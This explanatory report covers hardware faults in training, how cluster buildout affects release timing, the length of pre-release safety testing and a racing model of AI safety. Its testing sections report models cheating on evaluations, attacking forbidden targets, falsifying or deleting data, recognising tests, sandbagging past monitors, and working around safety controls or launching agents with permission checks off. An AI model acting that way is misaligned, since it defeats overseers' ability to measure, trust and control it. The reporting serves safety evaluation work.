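One wrong gradient can affect the whole model, because the chips add their gradients together and every copy of the model then applies the same wrong update. Comparing the copies doesn't reveal the error, since they still match. If nobody notices, later checkpoints contain the damage too, and engineers have to go back to a checkpoint from before the fault and repeat every step since. On Google's earlier large runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours, and the team had to repeat many steps that might have been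 corrupt.

Altenbernd and colleagues simulated hardware faults by flipping bits during matrix multiplications, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in a number's exponent, which sets its order of magnitude, had a measurable effect. Some faults in the backward pass raised the overall size of the gradients from about 2 to as much as 10^19. Others produced "not a number" values, which can spread through later calculations and halt a run. Most faults left the model's final performance almost unchanged, but in the detailed tests every affected run ended with different parameters from a clean run. As a stress test, the researchers injected faults far more often than real hardware produces them.

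They found faults in the forward pass much less harmful. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found an exception. Errors in the calculations that determine which other tokens the model uses when it processes a token caused lasting changes in training. A developer that watches only for sudden jumps in the gradients could therefore miss some harmful faults. Both studies used small models and workloads sized for a few machines at most, and they are better evidence of how errors spread than of how much those errors would harm a frontier model.

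To find the faulty machine, engineers usually repeat a calculation. Deterministic training produces the same bits every time from the same data and starting state, so any difference points to a hardware fault. Google now repeats a step as soon as its measurements look suspicious and compares the results from each device. The Chinese company Meituan also made its training deterministic and runs checks while parts of its chips are idle, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). Its run on tens of thousands of accelerators finished within 30 days, with the system available 98.48% of the time. Meta uses deterministic training to test individual servers, which requires switching off some faster algorithms.

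ByteDance uses a method that finds one faulty machine among many in two rounds of tests. With 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, it first reruns the job on six groups of four neighbours. Suppose the group with machines 12 to 15 gives a wrong result. The second round uses six new groups, each made by taking every sixth machine, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the only one in both failed groups. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty and that the error appears in both rounds, which may not happen if the fault is intermittent. Nvidia's diagnostic tool finds only 70% of such faults in ByteDance's clusters.

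Protection can take little time compared with a long investigation. Altenbernd and colleagues propose repeating the latest step whenever an update looks harmful, so a false alarm in the base example would add about nine seconds. The continuous protection that Xia and colleagues tested slows training by 1.65% to 6.76%, or two to ten days over the 145-day run. Without such measures, a handful of machines can take up a lot of engineers' time. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, all 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption came from seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers found the faulty server by working out which machine held that part of the model.

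## Does a bigger or sooner cluster bring a better model sooner?

Building a cluster quickly can bring a model forward by months if the developer has few other chips, as xAI's Grok 3 suggests. It makes less difference for a company that already uses a million chips, because its release dates depend more on experiments, training methods and the work after the main training run. xAI has built clusters faster than anyone, but according to Musk its models still trailed Anthropic's in late 2026.

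### The case for more chips

More computing has driven much of the progress in AI, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), and the leading companies have increased their spending on it. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year. A good model also leads to more computing, because it brings in customers whose payments buy more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel and estimates that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year.

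Extra chips can shorten the final training run or allow a larger one. They also let researchers test more ideas beforehand, some of which now need a lot of testing. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computing used to develop 36 improvements to pre-training found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources, the computing required doubled every year.

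A simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a sense of how much extra research chips might help. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it in this form:

> speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

With the same staff, twice as many research chips would make progress 37% faster, because 2^0.45 is about 1.37. Doubling the speed of progress would take 4.7 times as many chips. The exponents are rough, but under any formula of this kind, a company gets diminishing returns if it adds chips without adding people or AI systems to use them.

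### How well xAI used its chips

The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* describes an internal memo that put xAI's MFU at about 11% in the weeks before publication. The company had around 500,000 GPUs. A researcher at a rival firm called the figure "appallingly low", but said that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to get above 40%.

At an MFU of 11%, the base example would take 526 days instead of 145, twice the 8.6 months that Epoch considers the longest run worth making. But the memo's figure is probably an average over all of xAI's chips, and a single run can have a much higher MFU. For example, the average would be 11% if 100,000 of the 500,000 GPUs were training a model at 40% and the other 400,000 averaged 3.75% because many were idle, waiting for repairs or running small experiments. The training run would still take 145 days.

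Research tends to lower the average because researchers run experiments in batches and leave chips idle while they study the results. Chips that serve users can also have a low MFU, since they spend much of their time reading the model from memory. MFU also depends on which peak speed is used. If xAI measured against the 8-bit peak, its 11% equals about 22% by the 16-bit measure in the base example, and even a run at that average speed would take 263 days.

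The memo is better evidence that xAI wasted money than that its training run was slow. If all 500,000 GPUs were H100s, at 11% utilization they did as much useful arithmetic as 137,500 would at 40%. xAI could have gotten the same output with just over a quarter of the chips, so it wasted part of its advantage in construction.

### Why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1

Bloomberg reported on June 12, 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on Colossus 1 and two other campuses together. It ran into delays on the network between Colossus 1 and the other campuses, more than 10 miles away, and ageing network equipment made the delays worse. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) concludes from the report that SpaceX gave up Colossus 1 because it could not make the site work for Grok.

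Distance alone is unlikely to be the cause, since sites that exchange only gradients can be much farther apart than 10 miles. Links with too little capacity are a more plausible cause. The equipment at Colossus 1 was less than two years old, so "ageing" may just mean that it was slower than that at the newer sites.

The mix of chips also caused problems, but probably fewer than some accounts suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports an analysis by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, which counted roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 newer Blackwell chips. The article attributes the 11% MFU to fast chips at Colossus 1 waiting for slower ones, but The Information's account covers xAI as a whole.

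Differences in chip speed would not produce such a large effect. H200s calculate as fast as H100s, and each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the site's peak equals about 250,000 H100s. If every chip slowed to H100 speed, the site would still deliver the equivalent of 220,000 H100s, and an MFU of 40% would fall to 35%. Mixed hardware can reduce performance more than this if engineers have to tune their software for each type of chip, but xAI could also have left the 20,000 fastest chips out of the run.

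The rent gave SpaceX a strong reason to stop trying. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month, which would cover the $9.1 billion cost of the first Colossus 2 cluster in a little over seven months. That is $15 billion a year, while Mirae had estimated that Colossus 1 could earn only $5 billion to $6 billion, though the payment may also cover Anthropic's use of part of Colossus 2. Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 mainly to ease limits on its customers' use of Claude. This work is inference, which needs much less coordination between chips than training, so the site's weaknesses matter less to Anthropic.

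By November, renting computing to Anthropic and Google brought in more than half of SpaceX's income, and Musk had sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine (Udinmwen, *Sell compute because we can’t compete*, 2026). SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said the company was not giving up its own AI services, and Musk said it might take the rented capacity back if computing became very scarce (Ifeng Tech, *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光*, 2026). SpaceX has also put a team of rocket engineers in charge of its data centres. Their approach may slow its expansion, according to The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*.

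On November 10, 2026, Musk said the then-unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the International Business Times UK reported. He expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

xAI's record is weaker evidence against the value of chips than it seems. SpaceX had some of the largest single sites, but by Epoch AI's estimates, its AI business used only half as much computing as Anthropic and about a third as much as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Developers can rent chips they don't own, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats use and ownership separately. xAI built fastest but had the least computing of the five companies Epoch tracks, so its position in the race is roughly what we would expect if more computing leads to better models. Its record does count against the narrower idea that the speed of construction decides who leads.

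### Experiments take more than the final run

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The filing's research and development category includes both experiments and the runs that produce released models.

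The final runs seem to be a small part of that total. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. That is less than a fifth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29 days on the cluster in the base example. At the same efficiency, it would take about two and a half days on all of the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

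No company would use its chips that way, and the count for one model may leave out larger models that helped produce its training data. "Most" also allows for a few much larger runs, possibly including Opus 5.5. Even so, a shortage of chips for the final run probably didn't set the release dates of most of these models. Anthropic needed the rest of its research computing to work out what to run.

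Better methods can make up for a smaller cluster. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI estimates, a developer whose methods are a year ahead can match a rival with three times the chips. Epoch's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that extra computing in post-training brings different gains from extra computing in pre-training. Total FLOP is therefore a poor guide to the quality of two models trained in different ways.

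Post-training can also be harder to speed up. A larger cluster lets a model attempt more tasks at once, but if each attempt involves running a program for an hour, the developer still waits an hour for the result. People also have to design the tasks and check that the rewards encourage the right behaviour. Collecting and cleaning data can be hard to speed up too, and a shortage of good data can delay a developer that has plenty of chips. Safety tests add more time at the end.

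Users compete with researchers for chips. A developer that uses a new cluster for inference may not release its next model any sooner, though it will have more money for its next cluster. Anthropic faced this choice before it rented Colossus 1, when its paying customers often ran into usage limits.

### AI systems that do research

Developers now use AI systems to write code, run experiments and analyse results, which could change how much a cluster is worth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines measures the quantity of code and ignores its quality.

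The best outside evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

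The public part of the evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen before and after October 2025:

| Data or method | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
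| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Unreleased models account for part of the result. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 before Anthropic added its newer internal models. He notes that, with public models alone, a reader could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no lasting change of pace. The benchmarks are also weak because Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum score on many of them.

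METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If that is right, Anthropic has sped up mainly by changing how it does research. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

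Tadepalli disputes the 80%. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and some of the gain then comes from the chips. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and computing grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the growth. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own share is less than half. The two disagree less than they seem to, because METR ruled out faster growth in training computing, while Tadepalli's argument concerns all computing for research. His point seems sound, though limited, and it also supports building more clusters, mainly to run experiments.

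AI systems that do research also need chips. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, AI-driven research took about 12% of its research computing and safety work about 6% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). METR had planned to check how computing was divided between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic has since proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that developers publish such figures, and it plans to give outside evaluators access to the data.

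Readers have to take much of METR's judgment on trust. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is credible, but an outsider would need those estimates to separate the effect of AI from that of better ideas or more experiments.

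### From cluster to release

Developers rarely disclose which cluster trained a model or when the run began. xAI and Meta have said enough about a few models to give approximate waits:

| Model | Cluster | Cluster running | Release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Colossus 1, 100,000 GPUs | Sep 2, 2024 | Feb 17, 2025 | 5.5 months |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Meta, over 100,000 GPUs | By Oct 30, 2024 | Apr 5, 2025 | At least 5 months |
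| Grok 5 | Colossus 2, first 110,000 processors | Oct 2025 | Not released by Nov 10, 2026 | Over 12 months |

Musk had promised Grok 3 for the end of 2024, but it was released about seven weeks late. He said in early January 2025 that pre-training was complete, so that phase took about four months and everything after it took about six weeks. xAI was less than two years old when Grok 3 was released and immediately ranked first on LMArena, a site where people vote on answers from unnamed models.

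Grok 3 is the best evidence that building a cluster quickly can bring a model sooner. If xAI had started on empty land in April 2024 and taken the 16 months that Abilene took, its first chips would have been running in August 2025, six months after Grok 3 came out. The true gain was probably smaller, since xAI could have rented chips from a cloud company while it built.

Meta's cluster gave it two new models, but Meta could not make a bigger one that it thought worth releasing, even though it had the chips. Mark Zuckerberg told investors on October 30, 2024 that Llama 4 was training on more than 100,000 H100s, and Meta released two of the models the following April. The largest, Behemoth, was still in training then, and in May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

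Grok 5 has taken longest, although Colossus 2 was one of the fastest large sites to open. In November 2025 Musk expected to release the model in the first quarter of 2026, and a year later he still said it was a few months away. The reasons for the delay are not public. SpaceX may have changed the design, had trouble with training, used the chips for other versions of Grok or found that renting them out paid better.

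Three clusters from two companies are too few to estimate how much sooner a model arrives for each day saved in construction. The waits are also hard to compare, because a cluster's opening date may be months before or after the start of the relevant training run. Both companies advertised their clusters, so they may differ from developers that didn't. Anthropic would be a useful comparison, since it seems to have gained ground with much smaller training runs than Grok 4's, but it has not published which chips trained each Claude model or when.

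## How long are models tested before release, and what does a short test miss?

Outside testers usually get between three days and three weeks with a new frontier model before its release, judging by recent cases where the length was published. Developers also run their own tests but rarely give dates for them. A few days is enough time to run thousands of automated trials, but often not enough to design new experiments, work out why a model behaved as it did, or repeat a test after the developer has fixed a problem.

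### From trained model to release

xAI released Grok 3 about six weeks after pre-training ended, so post-training, testing and launch preparations all had to fit into that time. The testing has several parts. Capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Testers often run them on a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer any request, because an ordinary model's refusals can hide what it knows. Alignment tests look for models that deceive their users or ignore limits on what they may do. In red-teaming, people or other AI models attack the model, often to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past its refusals. Safeguard tests cover the whole product, including separate programs that watch conversations and block dangerous answers.

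The developer then decides whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI published this system card, a report on the model's tests and risks, when it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026.

Much of the testing work can start before training ends. Before the new model exists, developers can write test questions, build simulated computer networks and measure how well human experts do. They can then run capability tests on early checkpoints, which is useful because a model that can do something dangerous partway through training will probably be able to do it at the end. An early warning gives the developer time to prepare safeguards. Different teams can also test for biological, cyber and other risks at the same time, if they have enough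 staff and chips.

Other tests need the final model with its final safeguards, because a late change to either can introduce a weakness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that works on many forbidden requests, in just six hours of expert red-teaming. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not check whether the final configuration worked.

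Outside testers sometimes get the final version. METR (2026) had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, and a version without guardrails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives results for the final snapshots unless otherwise noted. Anthropic ran most of those tests itself, and its outside evaluators tested various versions.

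Testing mistakes can go unnoticed until after a model is released. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after the release because it had set up the tests wrongly.

### Documented testing periods

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026) collects published figures on how long outside testers had to test models before release. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and Chen spot-checked and corrected it. The table shows a selection of these figures and adds two newer models, GPT-6 Astra (from OpenAI's system card) and Claude Mythos 5.2 (from a summary by METR, 2026). SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Apollo Research mainly tests models for deception and sabotage.

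| Release | Model | Outside tester | Documented period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | Various experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release; length of access not published |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before release, inferred from dates |
| Sep 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About 1 week |
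| Apr 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Less than 1 week |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | 3 days |
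| Nov 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | Length not published; findings dated 47 days before release |

METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in 2024 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks, so these figures don't show a steady decline. AISI's time with Claude models fell from eight days to three working days in under three months. AISI later tested Mythos 5 but did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Most of the 2026 periods are short, but they come from different organisations doing different work.

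Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. METR first got access to GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before its release, but spent only three weeks on the evaluation. Chen found no recent model with a documented access period longer than those 20 days.

The table can't show how common short tests are, because many developers publish no dates and models that had no outside test don't appear. A tester who gets access a week before launch may also be able to work for only part of that week. The number of days is a poor guide to how many people took part or how many trials they could run, and it doesn't show how far the tested version differed from the released one. For example, METR recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on September 23, before the November 9 release, but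 it had tested an early snapshot.

The main public evidence on how long developers test their own models is a Financial Times report from April 2025. Eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models for it said they had been given just days for evaluations that used to get several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). GPT-4, by contrast, got six months, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations quicker and that it still tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

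The contrast with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change. The six months for GPT-4 cover most of the time between the recruitment of outside experts and the release, whereas the newer figure is the time individual testers got for their evaluations. But the accounts of eight people with direct knowledge are good evidence that testers had less time than before. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some outside testers also said they were getting far less time, in some cases days instead of weeks. Neither report gives a series of dates that would show how widespread the cuts were. Competition is the usual explanation for them.

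### What testers do with more time

Testers need time for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about practical laboratory problems, and OpenAI treats 80%, the experts' consensus score, as a warning level. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but it refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score was 90%. The model's real ability is probably between the two, and someone who saw only the 63% would have concluded that it was below the warning level. OpenAI treats its capability results as lower bounds, since better prompts, different tools or longer attempts might reveal more ability.

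Some attempts take more than a day. In one hacking test, Astra worked for 29 hours before it broke into a widely used web browser. Experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. Those 41 hours would take up more than half of a three-day test. Testers can run many attempts at once, but if all the attempts finish at the same time, testers can't use what they learn from one to improve the others.

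Reading the transcripts can change a test result substantially. METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of human work, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts at cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A tester who had only the final scores might have reported the higher number. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

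OpenAI found a similar flaw in one of its own biology tests. The model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and was not told how many were right. Some checkpoints worked out that only one was right because the name of a setting in the test software included "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by reading transcripts and has decided to retire the test.

Designing a new experiment can take longer than running it. Apollo received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and a second two days later, but it had less time to test than those dates suggest. It declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long. AISI also had limited time with GPT-6 Astra. It tested skills that could help the model hide its reasoning from a monitor, but could not complete tests of whether Astra could do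 this while working as an agent.

Reviewing a developer's methods also takes time. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outside organisations had the resources to repeat this, so outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's methods and results instead. Their recommendations changed the final procedure, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

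### How many trials a rare behaviour needs

Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 1,000 uses. If the trials are independent and resemble real use, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* trials is:

> 1 − 0.999^n

A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 trials has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100 trials and a 63% chance in 1,000. Testers need 2,995 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it and 4,603 for 99%. If they run about 3,000 trials and don't see it, they can be fairly confident that its rate is below 1 in 1,000, but it may still occur. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would occur about a thousand times a day if users gave the model ten million tasks a day.

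Whether 3,000 trials fit into a short test depends on how long each trial takes. With 100 running at a time, they would take five hours if each lasted ten minutes, but 36 days if each lasted 29 hours, as Astra's attack on the browser did.

AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment and told it more explicitly that the internet was off limits. Astra still attacked targets on the simulated internet in 2 of 500 trials. At that rate, a test of 100 trials would miss the behaviour about two times in three.

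Comparing two models takes even more trials. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. With only 3,000 tasks, the expected counts would have been about two for Astra and four for Sol, too few to tell which model was better.

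A precise rate for one set of tasks may not hold for another. In an earlier simulation, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol got round restrictions in a serious way in about 1 in 400 coding tasks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-5.6*). In the later comparison, after OpenAI had changed the tasks and categories, the same model's rate for all kinds of serious misbehaviour was only about 1 in 740.

More trials don't help if the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Apollo found signs of such awareness in half of the samples from Astra at its highest reasoning setting. Given so much awareness and so little time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Anthropic checked Claude Mythos 5.2 for the same problem, using tools that read the model's internal state. In 43% of the transcripts from its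 automated behaviour tests, awareness of being tested seemed to influence a choice the model made. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour.

If a model recognised half of its tests and behaved well in those, testers would need about 6,000 trials instead of 3,000, and no number would be enough if it recognised all of them. OpenAI checked its comparison by leaving out the tasks in which either model's written reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the improvement, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

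### Are days the right measure?

OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times is partly convincing, because automation can fit a lot of testing into a few days. In its three days with Astra, Apollo completed at least 30,000 runs of one experiment. The model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs and in none of 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm this would do. A small team working by hand could not have measured such a low rate even in months.

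OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks was larger still. One part of it used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, which would take 20 hours on 10,000 such chips. A developer with a large cluster can therefore do more testing in a weekend than one with a small cluster can in a month, if it is willing to divert chips from other work.

A count of the days of testing before release leaves out the work carried over from earlier models and the testing that continues after release. OpenAI tries jailbreaks found in earlier models on each new one. It continued to test GPT-5.6 during a limited preview and released Astra in stages, first to a limited set of organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

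Automation works best when testers already know what to look for. It saves less time when a model behaves unexpectedly, because people then have to understand the behaviour and build a new test for it. Apollo could run thousands of trials on Astra in three days, but it lacked the time to develop the new experiments it needed for Opus 4.6. Cutting testing from months to days therefore harms routine tests less than it might seem, but it seriously limits the search for new kinds of failure.

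### Testing before and during internal use

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, argues that testing just before release comes too late. He wrote that external deployment is "just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable, misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. In July 2026, during a safety test before release, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

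OpenAI has since required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely, and limited internal use at first. It also monitors Astra whenever it can use tools, including during training and evaluation. The monitoring software can alert staff, who can stop the work.

Testers can work on a saved checkpoint while training continues, so tests during training delay a run only if the developer pauses it to wait for the results. Pausing the 145-day run in the base example four times, for three days each, would add 12 days. An early checkpoint can behave differently from the finished model, so these tests would have to be done in addition to the later ones.

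Internal use can reveal behaviour that is too rare for most tests to catch. While Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos 5.1, monitoring detected it working around safety controls and, in very rare cases, starting other AI agents with their permission checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. Testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 uses. A company's own staff can supply that many through their normal work, but by then the model is already working on real systems.

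Monitoring can also miss bad behaviour. When OpenAI told Astra to do poorly on a test on purpose and hide it, the company's monitors often failed to notice. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported bad behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol in internal use. But METR would worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't check for this, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

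Hobbhahn's argument is strongest for harm that a model causes on its own initiative. But the danger from malicious users rises sharply at release, when millions of people can try to get past the safeguards. A developer therefore still needs to test the final product, even after testing the model throughout training.

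## Does competition lead companies to test less?

Competition has led Anthropic to drop its unconditional promise to pause if its safeguards fell short, as the company openly says. There is less evidence that competition shortens the tests themselves. In 2024, a Google event seems to have led OpenAI to shorten its testing of GPT-4o. For most models, though, the public record shows only that tests became shorter while the race became closer. But companies have also held back models they could have sold.

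### A race in which the fastest team wins

The best-known model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams want to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down:

> score = c − s

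The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, while the losers' precautions make no difference.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins. The size of μ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety.

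Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and *e* = 1. If the leader took full precautions, its score would be −0.2, and the other team could win with any safety level below 0.7. The leader therefore lowers its safety until the follower gains nothing by undercutting it, which happens at:

> leader's safety = gap in capability / e

Here the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. The follower could match the leader's score only by dropping every precaution, and an AI that is certain to fail is worth nothing to it. With *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower could still win by setting its own safety just below 0.3, but it does equally well by letting the leader win, because it values the leader's success half as much as its own, and half of 0.6 is 0.3.

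With μ = 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these average chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row. When every team's capability is known, adding teams usually narrows the gap between the top two. When no team's capability is known, adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so it has less to lose by lowering its safety. *To regulate or not* (2019), which uses a different model, also finds larger groups more dangerous, because they are more likely to include at least one team that ignores safety and wins.

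Danger also increases when teams know where they stand. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes large risks to stay ahead. Today's companies are nearest to the bottom row of the table, because benchmarks and frequent releases show each of them roughly where the others stand.

Extra teams can lower the risk, as an exception to the rule about the number of teams, if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut their precautions in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

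### Where the theory is weak

The model describes one race with one prize. AI companies release new systems every few months, so a company that loses one race can win the next, and second place still earns money. Companies therefore have less reason to take risks with each release than the model implies.

The theory also assumes that every team gets nothing after a disaster, which, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, means that the disaster hits all of them equally. A smaller failure, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, mostly hurts the customer and the company that sold the agent. The seller therefore has a commercial reason to test for such faults, and finding them improves the product, whereas the theory treats precautions purely as a delay.

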